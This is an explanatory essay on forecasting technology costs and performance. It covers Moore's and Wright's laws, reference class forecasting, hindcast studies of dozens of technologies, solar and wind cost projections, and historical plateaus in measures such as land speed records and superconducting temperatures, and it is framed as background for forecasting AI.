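# Stalled and Successful Technologies as Reference Classes for Forecasting AI

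## Technology curves and the questions forecasters put to them

Technology forecasters estimate how cheap or capable a technology will be at a later date. Much of their work starts from *performance curves*, which are yearly records of what one unit of a product cost or how well the product performed. Engineers and economists have collected these records for dozens of products, from aircraft to beer. Forecasters extend the curves to estimate future prices, and they also compare young technologies with older ones whose histories are known. People forecasting artificial intelligence do both, since AI has a short record of its own and many possible precedents.

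The transistor, the electronic switch in computer chips, has one of the steepest cost curves on record. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compiles cost series for 66 technologies, including 38 years of data on transistors. Transistor costs fell by about 39% in an average year, or roughly a hundred millionfold over the whole series. Ethylene, the gas used to make polyethylene plastic, is a more ordinary case. Its cost fell by about 6% a year and roughly halved over a 13-year series.

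The transistor's record would be unreadable on an ordinary axis. At that pace, the cost is below 1% of its starting value after ten years, so every later year would lie flat along the bottom of the chart. A logarithmic axis gives equal height to equal ratios, so a fall from $100 to $10 takes up as much room as a fall from ten cents to one cent. A cost that falls by the same percentage each year is a straight line on this axis, steep for transistors and shallow for ethylene, and a slowdown appears as a bend.

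Defining one unit of a technology is harder than it looks. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, acknowledge that no single number measures how good a technology is. A computer has a speed, a storage capacity, a size and a price, and a transistor inside a modern chip may perform quite differently from the separate component that preceded it. They use the inflation-adjusted cost of a unit anyway, because it lets them compare very different technologies. The measure works well for electricity, since a kilowatt-hour is the same in any decade, but poorly for television sets, because a price series misses their enormous improvements in quality.

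### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, who later ran the chip maker Intel, predicted in 1965 that the yearly doubling of components on a microchip would continue for at least a short while. In 1975 he revised the pace to a doubling every two years, as IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse* recounts. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) restates this as a claim about money: the cost per transistor falls exponentially over time. In its general form, Moore's law is the claim that a technology's cost falls, or its performance rises, by a roughly constant percentage each year:

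cost at time t = starting cost × e^(drift × t)

The drift is the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost, and it is negative when the technology is getting cheaper. Farmer and Lafond estimate it at −0.50 for transistors, −0.06 for ethylene and −0.02 for primary aluminum. Raising e to the drift gives each year's cost as a fraction of the previous year's. For transistors, e^(−0.50) is 0.61, so at that rate a transistor costs 61% of what it cost the year before.

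Real costs fluctuate around the formula, so forecasters add a random shock to each year's change. The typical size of the shocks is called the volatility. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) analyzes a solar-module series with a drift of −0.12 and a volatility of 0.15. With values like these, prices should rise in about one year out of five even while the trend holds.

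Wright's law is older and leaves the calendar out. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright plotted the labor cost of building a given model of airplane against the number already built, with both axes logarithmic, and drew a straight line, according to Phenomenal World's *Learning Curves* (2023). A straight line on such paper is a power law:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−w)

Here a is the cost of the first unit. Each doubling of cumulative production, meaning everything made so far, multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). The percentage fall per doubling, 1 − 2^(−w), is the *learning rate*. Some authors instead quote the "progress ratio", 2^(−w), so a progress ratio of 80% means a learning rate of 20%. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) defines both. RAND's *An Airframe Production Function* uses aircraft makers' names for the curve, "the Minus One-third Curve or the Eighty Per Cent Curve",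 and an exponent of one third gives a learning rate of about 20%.

From the 1960s the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, promoted a broader version of the idea that counted research, sales, advertising and overhead as well as factory labor. Energy analysts took it up later. *Learning Curves and Technology Assessment* (McDonald and Schrattenholzer, 2002) lists 42 learning rates, mostly for energy technologies, including 1.4% for hydropower plants, 14% for the Model T Ford and 20% for solar modules. For one type of gas-fired power plant the rate was −11% from 1981 to 1991 and 26% from 1991 to 1997. These rates are based on prices, which can change for reasons unrelated to engineering. McDonald and Schrattenholzer suggest that a few dominant sellers may have kept prices up during the earlier period.

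### Why the two laws are hard to tell apart

If cumulative production grows exponentially, at a logarithmic rate g each year, the production term in Wright's formula becomes a constant times e^(−w × g × t). The result is Moore's law with a drift of −w × g, as the engineer Sahal pointed out in 1979.

A 20% learning rate corresponds to a Wright's law exponent w of about 0.32, because 2^(−0.32) is 0.80. If cumulative production grows at a log rate of 0.30 a year, or 35% annually, the drift in log cost is −0.32 × 0.30, or about −0.10 a year. Cost then falls by a little over 9% a year, and fitting Moore's law to the same data would give the same line.

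Real data come close to this. The table lists the exponents, growth rates and drifts that Lafond and colleagues measured, and adds the learning rate and the product that Sahal's argument requires.

| Technology | w | Learning rate | Log growth of cumulative production, per year | −w × growth | Measured drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.849 | 44% | 0.582 | −0.494 | −0.498 |
| Solar modules | 0.380 | 23% | 0.318 | −0.121 | −0.121 |
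| Ethylene | 0.526 | 31% | 0.114 | −0.060 | −0.060 |
| Wind turbines | 0.071 | 5% | 0.357 | −0.025 | −0.038 |

Wind turbines fit worst, and their growth in cumulative production varied most from year to year. The table also shows that how fast a technology's cost falls depends on how quickly its cumulative production doubles, as well as on its learning rate. Ethylene has a higher learning rate than solar modules, yet its cost fell half as fast, because the world took six years to double its cumulative output of ethylene and only about two to double that of solar modules. Milk is the most extreme case. Its series measures performance instead of cost, and its exponent implies a learning rate of 83%, but cumulative production takes about a century to double, so the yearly gain is 2%.

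Cumulative production grows smoothly partly because it is a running total, so one bad year barely changes it. For primary aluminum, the volatility of yearly production is 0.26, against 0.04 for cumulative production. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost all of the 62 technologies they studied, which is why Moore's and Wright's laws do about equally well in hindcasts (forecasts of past data made using only the data before it).

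Whether production or time alone drives costs down still matters to anyone who wants to change the future as well as predict it. Government subsidies for solar panels will make the technology cheaper if production drives costs down, but if time alone does, they will only lead to more panels. Causation can also run the other way, because falling prices raise demand and therefore production. To separate these effects, researchers need cases in which production did not simply grow exponentially in response to price.

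American war production was such a case. Military demand had little to do with price, and output rose and then fell, according to a research summary by INET Oxford, an economics institute. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, concluded from the wartime records that production experience and the passage of time both lowered costs, in roughly similar proportions. That is good evidence that neither law alone explains falling costs, though it comes only from wartime products.

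Solar power will provide another test of Moore's law against Wright's law. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) calculate that at current growth rates solar and wind would provide all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth has to slow before then. They forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if they extend Moore's law, and $12 to $15 if they use Wright's law with plausible scenarios for slower deployment. They regard the choice of method as an open question.

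### Reference class forecasting

Both laws extrapolate from a technology's own past. Forecasters can also look at how similar cases turned out. A *reference class* is a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to a new case for their outcomes to serve as a guide.

The method comes from *Intuitive Prediction*, a report that the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) wrote for the US defense research agency. They distinguish information about the case at hand from information about the spread of outcomes in similar cases, and argue that people, including experts, rely far too heavily on the first. One result is the "planning fallacy", in which scientists and writers underestimate how long their projects will take even after years of missing deadlines. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, no strike occurs and the weather stays good. Each mishap is unlikely,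 but it is quite likely that at least one will happen. Their remedy is to ask how long similar projects usually take.

They also show how to combine the two kinds of knowledge. Suppose a publisher's instinct is that a book will sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type average 4,000. The publisher believes he could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time, which converts to a predictability score of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The forecast should therefore move only 0.6 of the way from the average to his instinctive estimate, giving 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. The less accurately he can pick the better seller, the closer the forecast should be to the average.

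Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning scholar, developed a procedure for applying reference classes to construction budgets. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg 2006) gives three steps: choose a class of past projects, establish the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project in that distribution. The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004. Its reference class for roads held 172 completed projects. Based on their overruns, a planner who accepts a 50% chance of going over budget should add 15% to the estimate, and one who accepts only a 20% chance should add 32%. For rail, the additions are 40% and 57%.

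Flyvbjerg also retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members guessed they would need 18 to 30 months. Somebody asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. He recalled that about 40% had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. The team carried on anyway and finished after eight years. If the expert had thought only of finished curricula, he would have got the duration about right but missed that 40% of teams never finished.

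Studies of performance curves also use reference classes when they pool many technologies. Nagy and colleagues treat each technology as a draw from a larger population, so the errors in past forecasts for chemicals and memory chips indicate how far off a forecast for solar panels might be. Choosing the class is the difficult step, and Flyvbjerg acknowledges that it is harder for unfamiliar technologies.

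### How fast, for how long, and when it is good enough

People often treat three questions about a technology's future as one: how fast it will improve, whether it will keep improving, and when it will be good enough for a given job. Evidence that settles one of these questions may not settle the others.

The speed of improvement is the easiest feature of a technology curve to measure, either as the drift or as the learning rate together with the growth of production. It varies widely between technologies. *Moore's Curse* warns against expecting other technologies to improve as fast as computer chips. In its examples, American corn yields have risen by 2% a year since 1950, and the energy needed to make a ton of steel fell by 1.7% a year between 1950 and 2010.

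However, a forecaster cannot tell from a measured rate of improvement how long it will last. Intercontinental travel sped up from about 35 kilometers per hour on the ocean liners of 1900 to 885 on the Boeing 707 in 1958, an average gain of 5.6% a year. Its speed has hardly changed since. A forecaster in 1958 who knew this rate exactly and extrapolated it to 1980 would have been badly wrong. Histories like this one are often drawn as an *S-curve*, which grows slowly, then fast, then levels off at a limit. Well below its limit, a standard S-curve is almost exactly an exponential, so the two look alike in their early years.

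Forecasters can sometimes see a limit to falling costs in advance by tracking the parts of a cost separately. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of onshore wind power into the turbine, which has become about 4% cheaper each year, and the rest of the investment (other equipment, installation, permits), which has shown no lasting decline. They suspect this is because bigger turbines are harder to put up. As the turbine's share shrinks, total cost falls more slowly and approaches a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. Solar has no such floor in their data, since the costs of modules and everything else have both fallen by about 12% a year. The wind forecast is still an extrapolation, because it assumes that flat costs will stay flat.

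Whether a technology is useful depends on facts that its own curve leaves out. People adopt a technology for a job once its performance, reliability and cost together beat the alternative they already have, a point called the *usefulness threshold*. Farmer and Lafond note that the price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years, while nuclear electricity became two or three times more expensive and the price of solar modules fell 2,330-fold between 1956 and 2013. Forecasting when solar will undercut coal requires both price curves, plus the cost of supplying power at night.

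Small errors in estimating how fast a technology's cost falls lead to large errors in forecasting when it will become competitive. McDonald and Schrattenholzer imagine a power technology that costs $2 per watt and must reach $1 to compete. At a learning rate of 20%, halving the cost takes about three doublings of installed capacity, or 9 gigawatts in their example. At 10%, it takes between six and seven doublings, or 96 gigawatts, and the extra spending needed to get there rises from $2 billion to $16 billion.

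*Learning Curves* describes how American offshore wind developers priced their energy credits years before construction, after turbine costs had fallen by nearly 40% in six years. Those prices made sense only if costs kept falling. In Europe, the most mature market, construction costs have shown no clear trend since about 2018. A 10% overrun on a fixed-price project could halve the return to its shareholders. Developers canceled more than 7 gigawatts of planned capacity in 2023. Offshore wind was by then much cheaper to build than in 2010, but at $120 to $150 per megawatt-hour before subsidy, it still cost more than typical peak power in the United States.

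## How well past cost trends have predicted later costs

The offshore wind developers bet that a trend would continue, and hindcasts measure how such bets would have turned out in the past. Hindcasting is a harder test than fitting a curve to the full record, because a formula with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost any past data and still mispredict next year's price. Three studies have run hindcasts on 51 to 62 technologies each. They draw mostly on the same collection, the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate samples would be.

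### Six formulas and 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues compared Moore's law, Wright's law and four alternatives. One was Wright's law with a one-year delay. Goddard's 1982 model relates cost to annual rather than cumulative output, and so ties lower costs to large factories rather than experience. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's model combines annual and cumulative output, and the economist William Nordhaus's combines time and cumulative output.

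Nordhaus's formula fitted the known data well, but its errors on later years were so large and inconsistent that Nagy and colleagues dropped it. Time and cumulative production usually rise together, so a formula that estimates a separate effect for each can make large errors when it extrapolates.

The other five formulas produced 37,745 forecast errors. Nagy and colleagues measured each one as the gap between the base-10 logarithms of the actual and the forecast cost. The square root of that gap started between 0.16 and 0.19 and grew by about 0.025 for each year of the forecast horizon. This means a typical cost forecast was off by about 10% after one year, by a factor of 1.5 after ten years and by a factor of nearly 3 after twenty.

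Wright's law predicted costs slightly better than the other laws. Goddard's formula did worst at short horizons and the Sinclair formula at long ones. The errors of Moore's law grew a little faster than those of Wright's law, but the difference was on the edge of statistical significance. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws, so the accuracy of a forecast depends more on the technology than on the law used. Beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminum were among the easiest to forecast.

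Nagy and colleagues used solar data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from household panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. In Baumgärtner and Farmer's data, solar electricity cost 9.7 cents in the average country in 2022, which is within that range but well above the central forecast. The comparison is loose because the average gives every country equal weight and does not separate household systems from others.

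### Cost as a random walk with drift

Nagy and colleagues fitted a line to the whole record and read the forecast off the line, as if costs always returned to it. Solar prices had risen above their line in the years before 2009, so the forecast began with an abrupt drop. Farmer and Lafond instead treat the logarithm of cost as a *random walk with drift*:

log cost next year = log cost this year + drift + random shock

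In this model, a shock changes the starting level for every later year, and the cost has no tendency to return to the old trend line. If more expensive materials raise the price of a solar module by 15% this year, the forecast for every later year also rises by 15%. Farmer and Lafond found this model more accurate on average than the fitted line, especially over short horizons.

The forecast of log cost τ years ahead is the latest log cost plus τ times the estimated drift. The estimated drift is the average yearly change in log cost over the last m years, which is the last value minus the first, divided by m. The forecast goes wrong for two reasons.

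If K is the volatility, each yearly shock has a variance of K². The variances of independent shocks add, so the total after τ years is τK². The forecast error from these shocks would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly.

The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, because it is an average of m noisy changes. Its variance is K²/m. The forecast multiplies any mistake in the drift by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ² and adds τ²K²/m to the total. Dividing everything by K² gives the normalized squared error:

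normalized squared error ≈ τ + τ²/m

The right-hand side no longer contains the volatility, so errors for transistors and beer can be pooled. The table shows the two parts for a forecaster with 5 years of data and one with 33.

| Years ahead (τ) | Accumulated shocks | Misjudged drift, m = 5 | Misjudged drift, m = 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 3.0 |
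| 20 | 20 | 80 | 12.1 |

With five years of data, error in estimating the drift contributes as much to the forecast error as the shocks do when forecasting five years ahead, and four fifths of the total when forecasting twenty years ahead. The forecaster also has to estimate the volatility, which multiplies the expected normalized error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of years of data. This doubles the error with 5 years of data and adds only 7% with 33.

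Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, after excluding 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. They based each forecast on six consecutive years of costs, which give five yearly changes, and made every forecast the data allowed up to 20 years ahead, for a total of 6,391 hindcasts. Six years is very little data, but a short window leaves more years to test the forecasts on. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce.

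### Why the errors were larger

The likely reason is *autocorrelation*, the tendency of one year's shock to resemble the last. Independent shocks often cancel, as when a good year follows a bad one. If bad years come in runs, fewer shocks cancel and the cost moves further from its trend. A run of bad years inside the data window also distorts the estimated drift.

Farmer and Lafond represent this with a parameter θ: each year's change contains a fresh shock plus θ times the previous year's fresh shock. The formula becomes

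normalized squared error ≈ [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

before the same correction for an estimated volatility. With θ at zero, this is the earlier formula. With θ at 0.63, the value that best matched the hindcasts, neighboring yearly changes have a correlation of 0.45, and over long horizons the squared error is about 1.9 times larger. The forecaster's central estimate stays the same. Farmer and Lafond tried using autocorrelation to improve that as well and gained only a few percent.

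Farmer and Lafond chose a θ of 0.63 because it made the predicted errors as large as the observed ones, so that match is not independent evidence for the model. When they measured θ directly on each technology and left out eight series with suspect estimates, the average was only 0.27. The higher value probably also absorbs other faults, such as trends that changed partway through, which the model does not represent separately. The model is better supported by the fact that one value of θ fitted all the horizons from 1 to 20 years, although the predicted errors were slightly too small for the first two. Farmer and Lafond also simulated thousands of artificial datasets with the same structure. The real errors were not unusual compared with simulations that set θ to 0.63, but were clearly unusual compared with those that set it to 0.25.

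Long series contribute far more hindcasts than short ones, because the number of hindcasts from a series grows roughly with the square of its length, at least until the 20-year limit applies. Based on the series lengths that Farmer and Lafond list, American milk yields, with 79 years of data, supply about 1,270 of the 6,391 hindcasts, while sorbitol, a sweetener with 8 years of data, supplies three. Only nine series are long enough to test a 20-year forecast, and milk accounts for 54 of the 121 hindcasts at that distance. Farmer and Lafond found the same broad pattern when they counted each technology equally, but the 20-year results still come from just nine technologies.

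The hindcasts showed no detectable bias toward optimism or pessimism up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs tended to fall slightly less than forecast. This might mean that improvement slows as technologies age, as an S-curve would suggest, or it might reflect the histories of the few technologies with long enough records.

Farmer and Lafond also varied the data window from 4 to 16 yearly changes. Errors shrank as the window lengthened, at about the rate the formula gives for a constant drift. If drifts changed often, shorter windows would do better because they leave out outdated data. Forecasters should therefore use all the data they have, at least for records of this length.

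### Faster improvement comes with larger errors

Technologies that improve quickly are also harder to forecast. Across the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond fitted a straight line relating volatility to drift:

volatility ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × (yearly fall in log cost)

The line accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility. On this line, a technology with a drift of −0.10 has a volatility of about 0.10, and one with a drift of −0.50 has a volatility of 0.40. Over ten years, accumulated shocks alone would typically put a cost forecast off by a factor of about 1.35 for the first technology and 3.5 for the second. DNA sequencing, the fastest improver in the sample, had a drift of −0.84 and a volatility of 0.83.

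Farmer and Lafond know of no prior reason to expect faster-improving technologies to have more volatile costs. They suggest that investors may face a trade-off between risk and return in technology, or that rapid improvement may amplify fluctuations. Transistors have a volatility of 0.24, well below the 0.40 this relation implies, so computer chips have improved unusually steadily even for a fast-improving technology.

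### Solar modules from 2013 to 2030

Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. From 33 yearly changes, they estimated a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. Forecasting the cost in 2030 meant looking 17 years ahead.

The expected change in log cost is 17 × −0.10 = −1.70, so the median forecast is 0.82 × e^(−1.70), or about $0.15 per watt. For the uncertainty, τ + τ²/m is 17 + 289/33, or 25.8. Autocorrelation of 0.63 raises this to 47.4. Multiplying by the squared volatility, 0.0225, gives a variance of 1.07 and a standard deviation of 1.03.

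For the 2030 price to equal or exceed the 2013 price, log cost would have to finish 1.70, or 1.65 standard deviations, above the forecast. The chance of that is about 5%, but it depends on the treatment of autocorrelation, falling to 3% with θ at 0.25 and 1.3% with θ at zero. The standard deviation of 1.03 in log cost also implies a very wide range of prices, from about 2 cents to $1.18 per watt within two standard deviations of the median.

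Later prices provide a partial check on the forecast. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the 2023 module price at about 26 cents per watt in 2020 dollars, or about 23 cents in 2013 dollars after adjusting for roughly 12% inflation between 2013 and 2020. The forecast median for 2023 was 30 cents, so modules became cheaper than expected, by a little over a third of a standard deviation. The drift over the decade was about −0.13 instead of the expected −0.10.

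The result supports the forecast only weakly because the forecast range was so wide. Two standard deviations around the 2023 median ran from 7 cents to $1.29, so a price that stayed at 82 cents for the whole decade would also have fallen inside it. One technology cannot show whether such wide ranges are right, so Farmer and Lafond relied on pooled errors across technologies. Baumgärtner and Farmer report that the method's forecasts of renewable costs have typically stayed within their 95% ranges so far.

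### Wright's law with the production figures supplied

Forecasting costs with Wright's law also requires forecasting how much the world will produce. In their hindcasts on 51 technologies, Lafond and colleagues used the true later production figures, which no forecaster would have had. Even so, Wright's law beat Moore's law only slightly, mostly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. The two laws' errors were usually similar in size and in the same direction.

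Their error formula explains why. In Wright's law, the error from accumulated shocks is still τ, but the part due to misjudging the learning rate is

(total future growth of log cumulative production)² / (sum of squared past yearly growth)

If cumulative production grows at a constant rate g, this expression becomes (τg)²/(mg²) = τ²/m, the same as in Moore's law. Wright's law can have a clear advantage only if past production growth varied a lot, because the learning rate is easier to estimate when costs respond to large swings in output. Growth in cumulative production rarely varies that much.

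By contrast, Alberth had reported in 2008 that experience curves were vastly better than time trends. He measured forecast horizons in doublings of cumulative production, up to six, whereas Lafond and colleagues used calendar years. Lafond and colleagues trust their comparison for predicting ordinary growth but recommend Wright's law where policy could alter production, provided production causes costs to fall. They also warn that their series come from published experience curves, not a representative sample, so the results may not carry over to other products.

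### Performance instead of cost

In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016) tested how well time and effort, as measured by patents, each explained performance in 28 fields of technology. A line fitted to log performance against time accounted for more than 70% of the variation (r² above 0.7) in all 28 fields. When they used patents instead of time, r² was below 0.5 in nine fields.

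Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in the working-paper version, add that Moore's law held even in fields where the number of patents had not grown exponentially. These fields separate the effects of time and effort better than most cost data do. They conclude that Moore's law suits long records covering many successive designs, while experience curves may suit a single design in one factory, the setting Wright studied. Patents are a rough measure of effort, however, so a weak fit could be due to the measure rather than the theory.

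A high r² is also much weaker evidence than a successful hindcast. If log performance rises steadily for the first half of a record and then stays flat for the second half, a straight line fitted to the whole record still has an r² of 0.80, assuming no noise. A technology that stopped improving decades ago can therefore pass the 0.7 threshold, and a forecaster who extrapolated the line would wrongly expect it to keep improving.

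*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a test of a performance trend, Moore's law. The study fitted the trend to the number of transistors on processors from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the next four years. All the later counts fell within the predicted range, though four years is a short horizon after 44 years of data.

Most technologies have no cost or performance record long enough to test forecasts against. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) counts a little over 30 fields with reliable measures of improvement, and those fields cover less than 15% of American patents. In software and clinical medicine, researchers have rarely if ever made the long series of measurements that a test needs. The success of hindcasts therefore applies only to fields where someone found a stable unit and kept measuring it.

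### When costs fell faster than anyone forecast

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts' cost forecasts with extrapolations from past data for six technologies: solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind, nuclear electricity and two types of electrolyzer, which split water to make hydrogen. The expert forecasts came from structured surveys. The extrapolations came from four statistical methods based on Moore's and Wright's laws, using only data from before each forecast date. The researchers checked both against actual costs in 2019, at most ten years later.

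The statistical methods' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. Their median forecasts were also closer to the 2019 cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by CMCC, a research institute that took part. Farmer and Lafond had noticed the same overconfidence in solar, where individual experts' ranges were narrow compared with Farmer and Lafond's own.

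But for five of the six technologies, the median forecasts from both approaches for 2019 were higher than the actual costs. Meng and colleagues attribute this to changes across the whole energy sector, as governments introduced policies to support clean technology and markets responded. A trend fitted to earlier years could not include these changes.

This seems to conflict with Farmer and Lafond's finding that costs fell a little less than forecast over long horizons. But Meng and colleagues looked no more than ten years ahead, a range in which Farmer and Lafond had found no clear bias. The studies also cover different periods and products. Many of the older series are chemicals from a 1972 book, while solar and wind had a decade of unusual political support before 2019. Neither overestimating nor underestimating later costs looks like a general rule.

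Six technologies is also a small sample. If forecasts were unbiased and their errors independent, at least five of six would come out too high about 11% of the time. Errors that share a cause, such as a worldwide energy policy, make such a run more likely. The result should widen a forecaster's range for related technologies more than it should shift the central estimate. A forecaster who treats the errors for solar, wind and batteries as independent will understate the chance that all three forecasts are wrong at once.

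Expert forecasts of technology costs have been both too low and too high. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for decades. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a collection of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks, which on average put battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but pack prices had reached that level by 2024.

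The same paper recommends learning curves as the default. It reports that battery costs fell 28% with each doubling of cumulative production, with an r² of 0.99, and projects a price of $27 in 2050. Getting there from $100 takes about four more doublings, or six years at the recent production growth of 60% a year. The projection therefore depends on how sharply that growth slows, which the fit to past prices doesn't show.

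### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their forecasts with about 570 projections of American solar and wind investment costs for 2040 from 13 integrated assessment models, which climate researchers use to explore how economies and emissions might develop. For solar, 85% of the projections were above their median forecast, and several scenarios had less solar capacity operating worldwide in 2040 than already exists. Much of the disagreement arose because many scenarios started from an outdated solar price that was too high. Once Baumgärtner and Farmer corrected the starting price, most projections came close to the median forecast. Some forecasts that look pessimistic about progress may therefore rely on outdated data.

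The researchers also tested whether countries with unusual installation costs move back toward the world average. They fitted a model to five-year windows of data and compared its forecasts with what happened in later years. Two years ahead, the correlation between forecast and actual deviations from that average was 0.78 for solar and 0.63 for wind. Pooling countries gives fewer independent tests than the number of countries suggests. Solar installation costs in 42 countries followed the global trend so closely that the researchers counted only about five independent series, or about 15 after subtracting the trend.

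Young technologies may not have a cost record long enough to extrapolate. One method instead asks experts to rate how complex the design is and how much each installation needs customizing, which they can judge more reliably than future cost. Researchers then assign the technology a range of learning rates from past products with similar ratings. Sievert and colleagues tested this method in 2024 on concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, according to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026). The projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. All three are now established technologies, so the test could not show how the method performs on one that never became established.

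A cost forecast can be wrong even when its learning rate is correct. *The structure of technological learning*, published in October 2026, projected the cost of electrolyzers under different assumptions about how experience spreads. In one version, every factory in the world benefits from all production. In others, experience stays within a region or a type of electrolyzer, or applies separately to each part of the plant. The projections differed substantially even when the learning rate was the same. It takes less new production to double one region's cumulative output than the world's, so the choice of boundary changes how much a given factory is expected to lower the cost.

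## What a stall is and how often improvement stops

The forecasting methods tested so far all extend a trend, so some of their worst errors should come when a trend ends. Counting how often trends end requires a definition of a stall that two people would apply the same way to the same curve.

A *stall*, or plateau, is a period of at least five years in which a measure that had been improving stops improving. The definition applies to one stated measure, such as dollars per watt or the length of the longest bridge span. The price of coal doesn't qualify because it has had no trend. The five-year minimum keeps one bad year, or the ordinary gap between two products, from counting as a stall.

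A five-year pause in a noisy cost series is weak evidence of a stall. Farmer and Lafond estimate a yearly drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15 for the log cost of solar modules. At those values, log cost should fall by 0.50 over five years, and if yearly shocks are independent, that change has a standard deviation of 0.15 × √5, or 0.34. Cost would then end the five years no lower than it began about 7% of the time, even though the trend is unchanged. The chance rises to about 13% if neighboring yearly changes have a correlation of 0.45, the value implied by the hindcasts. Records, such as the height of the tallest building, don't have this problem because they can't fall.

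Slow progress does not count as a stall. A cost that falls by 2% a year, as the cost of primary aluminum did, halves in 35 years.

Black-and-white television is harder to classify. Sets kept getting cheaper until buyers moved to color, so the technology was replaced without stalling. A technology can also improve in response to the one replacing it. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) describes how LCD monitors first overtook cathode-ray tubes in 1996, but Sony kept investing in tubes, which regained the lead for a few years before losing it for good in 2001.

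Abandonment happens earlier than a stall, before a technology comes into wide use. The technology may have been improving quickly when its backers gave up, and it often leaves no improvement curve.

Processor clock speed stalled while processors as a whole kept improving. Clock speed, the number of basic cycles a chip runs each second, rose for decades, reached about 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, and then stayed near that level for years. Engineers could no longer lower the voltage much as they shrank transistors, so faster chips would have overheated. But transistor counts kept doubling, and chip makers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. Whether progress had stopped therefore depended on whether a forecaster tracked clock speed or transistor counts.

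Prices can also make a technology look stalled while it is improving. According to *Technology Evolution* (2012), the average price of a personal computer held steady from 1992 to 1996 while computing power more than quadrupled. The price of a given amount of computing therefore fell by more than three quarters.

### Eighteen plateaus in eleven series

AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies to inform forecasts about AI, looked for stalls in eleven data series for *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023). Three of the series came from a 1981 book by Sahal and eight from the group's earlier work. The researchers looked for places where the curve visibly flattened and did no statistical analysis. They found 23 periods of progress, which lasted 5 to 78 years and averaged 20, and 18 plateaus, which lasted 5 to 53 years and averaged 21.

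| Measure | Years examined | Start of each plateau (length in years) |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel efficiency of farm tractors | 1920–1970 | 1940 (30) |
| Pulling force of locomotives | 1904–1967 | 1955 (10) |
| Efficiency of steam power plants | 1920–1970 | 1933 (5), 1943 (5), 1960 (10) |
| Highest altitude reached by a person | 1920–2023 | 1935 (16), 1970 (53) |
| Land speed record | 1898–1997 | 1909 (12), 1939 (24), 1970 (27) |
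| Tallest structure | 1950–2020 | 1963 (46) |
| Highest superconducting temperature | 1910–2020 | 1988 (27) |
| Particle accelerator energy | 1930–2010 | 1935 (5), 1960 (20) |
| Brightest artificial light | 1936–2010 | 1943 (17), 1976 (19) |
| Optical fiber capacity times distance | 1975–2000 | 1985 (5) |
| Longest bridge span | 1900–2020 | 1937 (45) |

The plateaus add up to 376 years and the periods of progress to about 460, so these measures were flat about 45% of the time. Three plateaus (tractors, the last one for steam plants, and altitude since 1970) were still going when the data ended, so the true average length is probably more than 21 years.

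Superconductors carry electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. Mercury, the first one discovered, must be colder than about 4 kelvin (K), or 4 degrees above absolute zero. By 1974 the record was 23 K. In 1986 physicists found the first of a new family of ceramics, the cuprates. It worked at 35 K, and within a year another cuprate reached 93 K. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts the record's rise at 0.41 K a year before the cuprates and 5.7 K a year afterward. The plateau in the table begins soon after that rapid rise and ends in 2015, when physicists reported that a hydrogen–sulfur compound superconducts at 203 K, though only under enormous pressure.

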